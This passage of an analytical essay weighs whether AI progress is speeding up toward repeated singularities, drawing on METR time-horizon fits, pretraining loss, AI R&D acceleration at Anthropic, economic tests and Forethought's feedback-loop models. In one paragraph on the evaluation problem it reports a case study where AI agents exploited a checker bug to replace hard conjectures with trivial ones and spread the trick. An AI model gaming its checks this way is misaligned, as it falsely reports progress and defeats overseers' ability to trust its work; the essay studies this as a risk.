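where H is the time horizon, t₁ is the date of the singularity, C sets the scale and q is 1/B, with B the feedback exponent. With q at 2, so that B is 0.5, the squared errors added up to 0.21. For an exponential they added up to 1.29. The contributor concluded that a singularity might be near and that people should perhaps expect advanced AI sooner.

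Another contributor read the code and found that the comparison was unfair. The first contributor had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the curves by their errors in the horizons, which favoured the hyperbola. When both curves were fitted to the horizons, the exponential's total error fell to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. When both were fitted to the logarithms, the hyperbola did far worse, with a total error of about 6.9. The first contributor agreed and corrected the post.

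Whether to fit the raw horizons or their logarithms matters because the horizons cover a wide range. In a raw fit, a 10 percent error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which counts as much as predicting zero for a 12-minute horizon. The raw fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. A fit to the logarithms gives earlier models weight too, so it seems better for a claim about the whole trend.

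This correction removed the evidence for the hyperbola but did not establish that the growth was exponential. The second contributor also tried a double exponential, which looked almost identical to the exponential and had a very similar error. An S-curve had a lower error than the exponential, though it also had more adjustable parameters. The double exponential predicts much faster growth than the exponential, while the S-curve predicts much slower growth.

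Progress since then has been faster than the seven-month trend. This doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic, because a single switch to a faster exponential also explains it.

### The rival curves in 2027 and 2029

The table below compares five continuations of METR's trend. All start from 27 hours in November 2026, and all but the first have an initial doubling time of about 3.6 months. The hyperbola assumes that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before (a B of about 0.15), which puts the singularity exactly three years after the start. The S-curve has a ceiling of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

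| Curve | March 2025, run backwards | November 2027 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast spell ends, seven-month doublings return | 34 minutes | 89 hours | 954 hours |
| S-curve | 33 minutes | 249 hours | 1,878 hours |
| Exponential | 34 minutes | 272 hours | about 27,600 hours |
| Double exponential | 98 minutes | 365 hours | about 2.2 million hours |
| Hyperbola | 89 minutes | 389 hours | infinite |

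METR's actual figure for March 2025, about an hour, is roughly midway between the exponential and the hyperbola, so recent data don't favour either curve. A year ahead, the highest forecast is only about four times the lowest, or 1.6 times without the first row. By November 2029, the forecasts range from about half a year of work to infinity.

The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, and the exponential and the hyperbola won't differ by that much until about November 2028. If measurements remain that uncertain, forecasters who rely on the latest model alone couldn't tell the two curves apart until two-thirds of the time to the supposed singularity had passed. Measuring a series of models would distinguish the curves sooner, but only if METR could keep making longer tasks and finding people to do them.

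### The fall in pretraining loss

Time horizons measure finished products. OpenAI has also published figures for pretraining, an earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

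*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports models' loss on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so the typical probability they assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 percent. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 (47 percent), began to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

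In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown instead.

The factor of seven is high in large part because the comparison is with a period of little progress. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would take half a year at the new pace. So OpenAI had made fast progress on this measure before, then nearly stopped, then started again.

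Some of the flat stretch may come from a change in measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss can stay level while the model improves. Mowshowitz mentions this concern and reports that Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

LessWrong contributor gw thinks the public record explains most of the bend (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept having ideas and the company kept buying computers. It solved the problem in about March 2026 and applied the accumulated ideas and spare computing power within a few months. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described the model of that date as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right,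 the fast fall will slow when the backlog runs out.

OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If that is right, the steepest bend in the published data mainly reflects spending and timing, and only slightly reflects feedback.

The loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. But he points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their loss barely changed.

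### Spending, a new method or feedback

The strongest evidence for feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI doing research.

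Outsiders can't check that last figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

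The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor about a year later and seem to have followed a roughly straight line since. Nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation for this later speed-up, which is that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credits the 2024 speed-up to AI agents, because the agents of that time were not good enough to cause it.

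If two companies each switched once, about a year apart, a record of only the leading company would show two breaks in trend, which could be mistaken for evidence of the repetition premise. But if each break had doubled the pace of the whole field, progress would now be four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist finds no sign of that.

METR's case for a lasting change of pace relies heavily on three internal models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at the release of Mythos, a larger model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63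 times the old one also matches the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of a software intelligence explosion, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that even the sceptical reading gives some support to an explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI labour caused the speed-up, the first link is stronger than he had thought. If it didn't, the same effort must have produced more progress, so the third link is stronger. He adds that a doubling of pace without a shortage of compute counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, though compute could still become a bottleneck later.

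The argument about the third link is weaker if the easier progress came from one new method. Reinforcement learning may have made AI research more productive for a few years without changing how quickly ideas get harder to find after that. Even if AI labour explains the whole speed-up, one change of slope is not evidence of continuing acceleration. The rate of progress would have to keep rising as AI improves.

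### Infinity on a scale

Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure it, as Ord shows with chess. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a third every year, which is exponential. This weakens Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, since those gains were exponential when measured as odds.

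If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, so replacing odds with Elo, which is a logarithmic scale, can't remove a singularity. Changing the scale does matter when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't.

Ord's example is reliability, which engineers often measure as the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work, and better training cuts that number by 2 every year.

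| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Average hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The right-hand column is exactly a hyperbola with B = 1 and a singularity at year 5. But the improvement was the same every year, and in year 5 the system only stops making mistakes on this kind of work. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of measure.

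METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A model with an infinite horizon would complete the kind of tasks METR tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It would be a remarkable tool, but Ord notes that it might still learn inefficiently from few examples, fail to keep learning on the job or lack creativity. Other systems might do the same tasks with far less computing power, or do much harder ones. An infinite horizon also would not make research infinitely fast, because it measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, not how quickly the model works.

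Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the horizon to become super-exponential for a related reason. An AI that can plan and correct its own errors well enough to complete a task of several weeks should also be able to manage one of several months. If so, the horizon could bend upwards even if human researchers kept working at their usual pace. An upward bend in METR's graph is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement unless other measures bend as well.

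Pretraining loss has the opposite problem, because it has a floor. No model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki says nobody knows how low the loss can go. Suppose the floor is 0.6. A model at 0.76 that improves by 0.156 a year would reach it in about a year, so the recent straight line would have to flatten before then. Progress would appear to stall on this measure even if, as Pachocki expects, smaller reductions in loss near the floor brought larger gains in intelligence. Extending the same straight line but plotting 1/(loss − 0.6) would instead show a singularity within about a year, because the denominator would reach zero.

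### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

National accounts avoid some of these problems, because output and income don't depend on a choice of benchmark. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist Nordhaus (2017) asked what the accounts would show if information technology were about to make growth accelerate without limit. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53 percent a year since 1940. But he notes that consumers still need food, which computing can't supply, and production still needs labour, energy and materials.

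The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else. Suppose people spend a tenth of their budget on information, and its relative price falls 53 percent a year, or about a thousandfold in nine years. With an elasticity of 2, they buy so much more information that it makes up 99 percent of their spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only about 30 times as much, and its share drops to roughly a third of 1 percent. In that case, however fast computers get, the economy's growth depends on the sectors that improve slowly.

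Growth can be fast if consumers easily substitute information for other goods, but this can't produce a singularity. As spending shifts towards information, consumption growth approaches the rate of productivity growth in the information sector but doesn't exceed it. Growth can rise without limit only if information can easily replace other inputs in production. The parallel question in AI research is whether research labour can replace compute.

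Nordhaus tested the consumer side by comparing changes in price and spending across 89 categories of American expenditure from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending. Substitution was therefore inelastic, and this test for a singularity was negative. On the production side, a singularity should speed up productivity growth and raise capital's share of income as capital replaces workers. Nordhaus noted that productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years, and he concluded from all his tests that the singularity was not near.

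American productivity and labour share data support different conclusions. Output per hour has grown by about 2.1 percent a year on average since 1947, a rate that doubles it every 33 years. Growth would have to rise well above that average and keep rising to signal a singularity.

A singularity would require labour's share of income to fall, and in America it has fallen since about 2000. But the share can fall without any change in technology, because profits are high or workers have little bargaining power. In Nordhaus's mechanism, productivity should grow faster as the shift towards capital happens, but productivity growth slowed for more than a decade after about 2005.

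Growth in total output is a less reliable sign, because investment in AI raises it directly. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive. As with OpenAI's loss curve, an apparent acceleration may come partly from higher spending.

These tests would also miss the early stages of an explosion. AI companies are a small part of the economy, so their research could become many times faster before national productivity changed. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode likewise shows up in national accounts only a few years before the jump.

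## Whether one AI feedback loop sets off the next, and where the chain ends

METR's finding at Anthropic concerns one feedback loop, in which AI software helps produce better AI software. One loop can explain one acceleration, but the repetition premise requires something that starts another, and the best candidate is a different loop. Once AI can improve software, it might design better chips and later run the factories that make them. Each success would then help cause the next, so the case for a series would no longer depend on a fitted curve or on two past revolutions.

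### Software, chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, work this idea out for three loops:

- In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, training data and everything else about AI except the hardware.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who then design better chips.
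- In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and operate them. More factories make more chips, which train better AI, which designs better robots.

The loops run at very different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though some post-training improvements take much less. A factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but the design makes little difference until many of the new chips have been made. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling about once a year in early 2025, which suggests that printing as many chips as already exist takes around a year. Building a new factory takes years.

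| Loop | Time for one cycle | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The last column measures effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency the same as a doubling of hardware. The chances don't account for regulation, war or other human obstacles.

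The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots can copy themselves. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so this loop starts at the break-even point, and any improvement in robot design puts it above that point. Scarce minerals could pull it back below, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that, across the whole economy, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

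The percentages are judgements, and Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains them only qualitatively. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerates by itself would be higher, at 82.5 percent for the first pair and 96.5 percent for all three. Taken at face value, their figures imply that the loops tend to fail together. That is plausible, since all three depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it weakens the case for expecting a later loop to produce an explosion if software alone does not.

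A successful software loop could help the others by supplying a huge number of AI researchers to work on chip design and look for quicker ways to build factories. But chip research is harder to automate than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't develop AI, the tasks are more varied, and researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world. Building and running factories also requires advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

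A later feedback loop can also restart an earlier one. Better chips make room for software suited to them, so a software loop that had run out of improvements could start again when new chips arrived. This would produce a real series of breaks in trend, with a burst of software progress after each new generation of hardware. But the bursts would come sooner each time only if the hardware cycle kept getting shorter.

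### When linked sectors explode

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts such links into an economic model. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which research in each sector can raise the productivity of research in the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

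A simplified case with two sectors shows how this can happen. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and on chips, and that companies spend a constant amount on chips. The amount of AI labour is then software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Let r₁ be the returns to research in software and r₂ the returns in chips. Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency r₁ times and chip performance r₂ times, so it doubles AI labour r₁ + r₂ times. Growth accelerates if

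r₁ + r₂ > 1

If both returns are 0.6, each loop alone would slow down, but the two together accelerate because their returns add up to 1.2. Economic feedback also adds to the sum, by another 0.2 if companies buy 15 percent more chips whenever AI labour doubles.

If AI does only a share s of chip research, so that 1 percent more AI labour adds s percent to the research effort, the condition becomes r₁ + s × r₂ > 1. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The table is based on the assumptions that r₂ is 5, r₁ is 0.8, λ (a measure of how well researchers work in parallel) is 0.6 in both sectors, and the first doubling of AI labour takes six months.

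| Share of chip research done by AI | Sum of returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 101% | never |
| 5% | 1.05 | 99.6% | about 140 years |
| 50% | 3.3 | 85% | 3.3 years |
| all | 5.8 | 71% | 1.7 years |

Automating 5 percent of chip research is enough to turn a slowing process into an accelerating one, though the acceleration is barely noticeable at first. Growth accelerates much faster in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5 percent automated, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

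The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. The historical figure of five doublings includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits.

If the world moved down the table, growth would break from its trend several times, each time because AI had taken over more of the work. This is the best support that a model of linked sectors gives the repetition premise. But the table ends, because an economy has only so many sectors and tasks to automate. Once AI does all of them, no further break of this kind can happen. The sectors would also share one singularity. In the two-sector case, software efficiency and chip performance go to infinity on the same date because each depends on the other.

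### The fastest loop comes first

The loops will probably start in order of speed, with software first and factories last. This makes it hard for each acceleration to outdo the one before.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending on hardware and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which gives 11.25. At 11.25-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles every 3.4 months. If automation made software progress ten times as fast, the doubling time would fall to about three weeks. Once software ran out of improvements, only hardware and spending would still grow. If they grew at their old rates, the doubling time would rise to 6.3 months, so progress would be slower than before the speedup.

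The chip loops would have to double the world's computing power in less than three weeks to cause a further acceleration after that peak. Nvidia's sales of AI chips took about a year to double.

Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate. Progress speeds up only when robots build the factories. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
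- In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold. Later explosions that involve chips start somewhat slowly and also become extremely fast in the end.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. That shortens the delays in the chip loops so much that they take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

Only the bumpy scenario has separate accelerations. The gradual one has a single long acceleration, and in the rapid one the loops merge. So a stronger link between the loops doesn't necessarily make a series more likely. If the link is weak, the next acceleration takes a long time to arrive and may never come. If the link is very strong, the accelerations run together, and a graph of AI progress would show a single explosion even though it had several causes.

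The later explosion in the bumpy scenario might eventually pass the peak of the first, and it would then count as a second break. But it could take years to arrive, while the software explosion took months. The scenario therefore supports the claim that accelerations repeat but counts against the claim that they come at shrinking intervals.

The strength of the link depends on what AI can do in each field. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up research in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. A software explosion mostly raises productivity at tasks AI can already do. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, the tasks left to humans would then limit what even unlimited AI labour could achieve. To get past that limit in chip research, AI would have to take over laboratory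 work.

Physical delays limit the link in much the same way. Suppose a chip factory takes three years, one for design and planning and two for construction. If AI did the design and planning instantly, the total would fall to two years. After that, only faster construction would help, and AI has to learn how to build faster partly by building things. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that AI may come up with hypotheses at digital speed, but testing them still takes as long as the chemical reactions and other physical processes involved.

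Davidson and colleagues think these delays can shrink a great deal. They cite fruit flies as evidence that physical things can multiply fast. In warm conditions a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies can become about 200 in eight days. The population, and with it the number of fly brains, doubles roughly once a day. Unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, so this is weak evidence about chip factories. But evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible way to copy a computer.

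They conclude from this and from the speed of the quickest software improvements that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as recent progress. They stress that this theoretical limit is hard to estimate and that an even faster pace is conceivable. Still, the limit leaves little room for repeated jumps in the pace of AI progress, because a single jump as large as the one Hanson estimated for farming or industry would exceed it, although his figures are for economic output.

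Davidson and colleagues admit that their choice of three loops is somewhat arbitrary. Designing a chip, improving the machines that print it and discovering new materials could each count as a loop, with delays that range from weeks to many years. A forecaster who expects one acceleration per loop can therefore predict more accelerations just by dividing the loops more finely, a weakness shared by the lists of historical milestones.

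### Many changes on one curve

The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues describes a series of transformative changes to society, which AI would bring about through breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology if its progress kept accelerating. These changes need not be breaks in the growth of AI itself, so describing them is not an endorsement of repeated singularities.

An example in the report shows how one smooth curve can produce such a series. In it, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold every year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Only governments and the largest companies could pay for it today, but a university department could within six years and many individuals could within ten. Each stage might transform a different part of society. The cost would fall at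 the same percentage rate throughout, even if the best AI systems stopped getting more capable.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes another series of this kind. If AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, people will face hard decisions in rapid succession, on matters such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. If the century took four years, everything would happen 25 times as fast, and decisions that used to come once a decade would come about every five months. That pace could overwhelm governments, but the interval between decisions would stay constant, and a single acceleration is enough to explain the series.

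Genewein and colleagues examine how AI might get from the level of a typical person to superintelligence. They set the bar for superintelligence high: the system has to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years. They describe four pathways:

- Developers could continue to scale up computing power, models and data.
- Researchers could find a new paradigm, such as a very different architecture or way of learning.
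- Large groups of AI systems could achieve together what none of them can alone, as companies and research institutes do.
- AI could improve itself recursively, through better designs, better training data or a better division of labour.

Progress on one pathway can help the others, and according to the report they are likely to run in parallel. That makes compounding possible, but it also tends to make it harder to tell where one pathway gives way to another. For example, if scaling stalled, researchers would probably look harder for a new paradigm. If the new paradigm only restored the old rate of progress, the long-run trend might show no break.

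AI systems working in groups could matter even if individual systems stop improving. A company with more computing power can run more copies of a system, and the copies can share what they have learned much faster than people can. Nobody yet knows how the ability of such a group grows with its size. Larger groups need more coordination, so the gains from adding copies might shrink quickly.

With low confidence, Genewein and colleagues expect AI either to level off before it reaches human level or to pass relatively smoothly from human level to a weak form of superintelligence. But they can't rule out an intelligence explosion. They see no historical precedent that would let anyone fit a forecasting model to recursive self-improvement, and think the process could explode, taper off quickly or do something in between.

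### Data, algorithms and hardware

Any chain of accelerations has to end if the inputs run out. Data may become scarce first. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. AI can generate more, but models that train naively on their own output level off or get worse. Training on generated data works better when the results can be checked. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. But Genewein and colleagues also cite it as a self-improving process that eventually levelled off.

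Most research has no such referee, which creates what the report calls the evaluation problem. A self-improvement loop needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and human judges can't keep up once AI is faster and better than they are. In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some agents reported the cheating but had no power to stop it. A loop like this would appear to make rapid progress even though the real work had stalled. The problem could affect software, chip design and robotics, so later loops would not necessarily avoid it.

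Algorithmic efficiency has a limit too, though a very uncertain one. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train. They put human learning at about 10²⁴ operations, so AI could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They guess that a further ten-millionfold gain is possible, which gives the 10¹² in the earlier table.

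The height of the ceiling also limits how much growth can accelerate. If B is 0.1, a 10¹²-fold gain (about 40 doublings) makes progress 16 times as fast at the end as at the start. If the chip loops raise the total gain to 10²³, or 76 doublings, the same feedback makes progress about 200 times as fast, which is a good reason to take the later loops seriously. This calculation assumes that feedback stays equally strong up to the ceiling, whereas in Forethought's earlier model the returns to software research fall steadily on the way there.

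For chips, Davidson and colleagues expect about a hundredfold improvement within the current way of making them, and about a millionfold if the technology approaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt can power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. Jafari and colleagues use the limit to calculate a ceiling on improvement from a data centre's power supply. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that ceiling.

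### Is there a limit to intelligence?

The best-understood theoretical limit comes from a measure of intelligence called the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. A hypothetical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, and no computer can run it. Intelligence in this sense can't go to infinity, however much chips and algorithms improve. Simple approximations to AIXI do improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that this power has to grow very rapidly to produce steady, linear gains.

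AI may still be far from any limit that matters in practice. Playing chess perfectly would require searching more positions than any computer could handle, but programs already play far better than people by searching a tiny fraction of them. According to the report, the same may be true of many other problems, so proofs that something is impossible to do perfectly reveal little about what AI will achieve.

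Training data might impose a nearer limit. The report's "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. According to the report, a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from experiments, AI progress might eventually slow to the pace of laboratory science. The recent AI proofs of famous conjectures are some evidence against a low barrier, though most of them work within mathematics that people had already developed.

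### How many growth modes would energy allow?

Energy gives a rough way to count how many more growth modes are physically possible. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much and allows between 12 and 13 doublings. The Sun's whole output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which allows 44 doublings from today's level.

Nuclear power could supply more energy than the Earth gets from sunlight, but releasing as much waste heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun would warm it by around 50°C. For its energy use to double more than 13 times, an economy would have to do most of its growing in space.

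Davidson and colleagues give similar figures for chip production. They think it could grow 10⁵-fold (about 17 doublings) with energy captured on Earth, and another 10⁹-fold (about 30 doublings) with all the Sun's energy. Their figure for the Earth is higher than the one for total energy use, presumably because chips now use only a small share of the world's energy and could take over much of the rest.

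In Hanson's account, past human growth modes each lasted roughly seven to ten doublings of output. If output grows in step with energy use, the Earth could support one more complete mode, and the Sun's total energy output could support four to six.

Even four may be too many. If output doubled every two weeks in the next mode, as Hanson suggested, and each later mode were 100 times as fast as the one before, the first new mode would be using all of the Earth's sunlight within about six months. Output would double every 3.4 hours in the second mode and every two minutes in the third. Light takes over 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so in the third mode an economy that wide couldn't send a message from one side to the other before output doubled, let alone move materials. Smaller speed-ups would delay this problem, but they would also make the later modes less like past revolutions.

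The main objection to this calculation is that value may outgrow energy use. A better medicine or proof can be worth far more than an older one without taking more energy to produce. World output has grown faster than energy use for decades, and computing has even more scope for this. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software and chips could increase effective compute 10¹⁸-fold without using more energy. That is about 60 doublings, more than the 44 doublings of energy use that the Sun allows.

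Energy doesn't set a simple ceiling on output, as the objection says, but efficiency gains have limits too. Once they reach those limits, value could keep growing only if people came to spend almost everything on things that need ever less energy per dollar. Food, transport and machines would have to shrink to a negligible share of spending, but Nordhaus's data on American consumers suggest the opposite trend.

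Davidson and colleagues allow enough room for improvement in software, chips and solar energy to increase effective compute 10³²-fold in total, or about 106 doublings. If each mode lasted seven to ten doublings, that would allow 10 to 15 more modes. But each mode would also have to be faster than the last, and at some point the generation time that Ord describes can't get any shorter. If the shortest possible doubling time is one day, the economy could go through all 106 doublings in three and a half months without another break in trend until it neared the ceiling.
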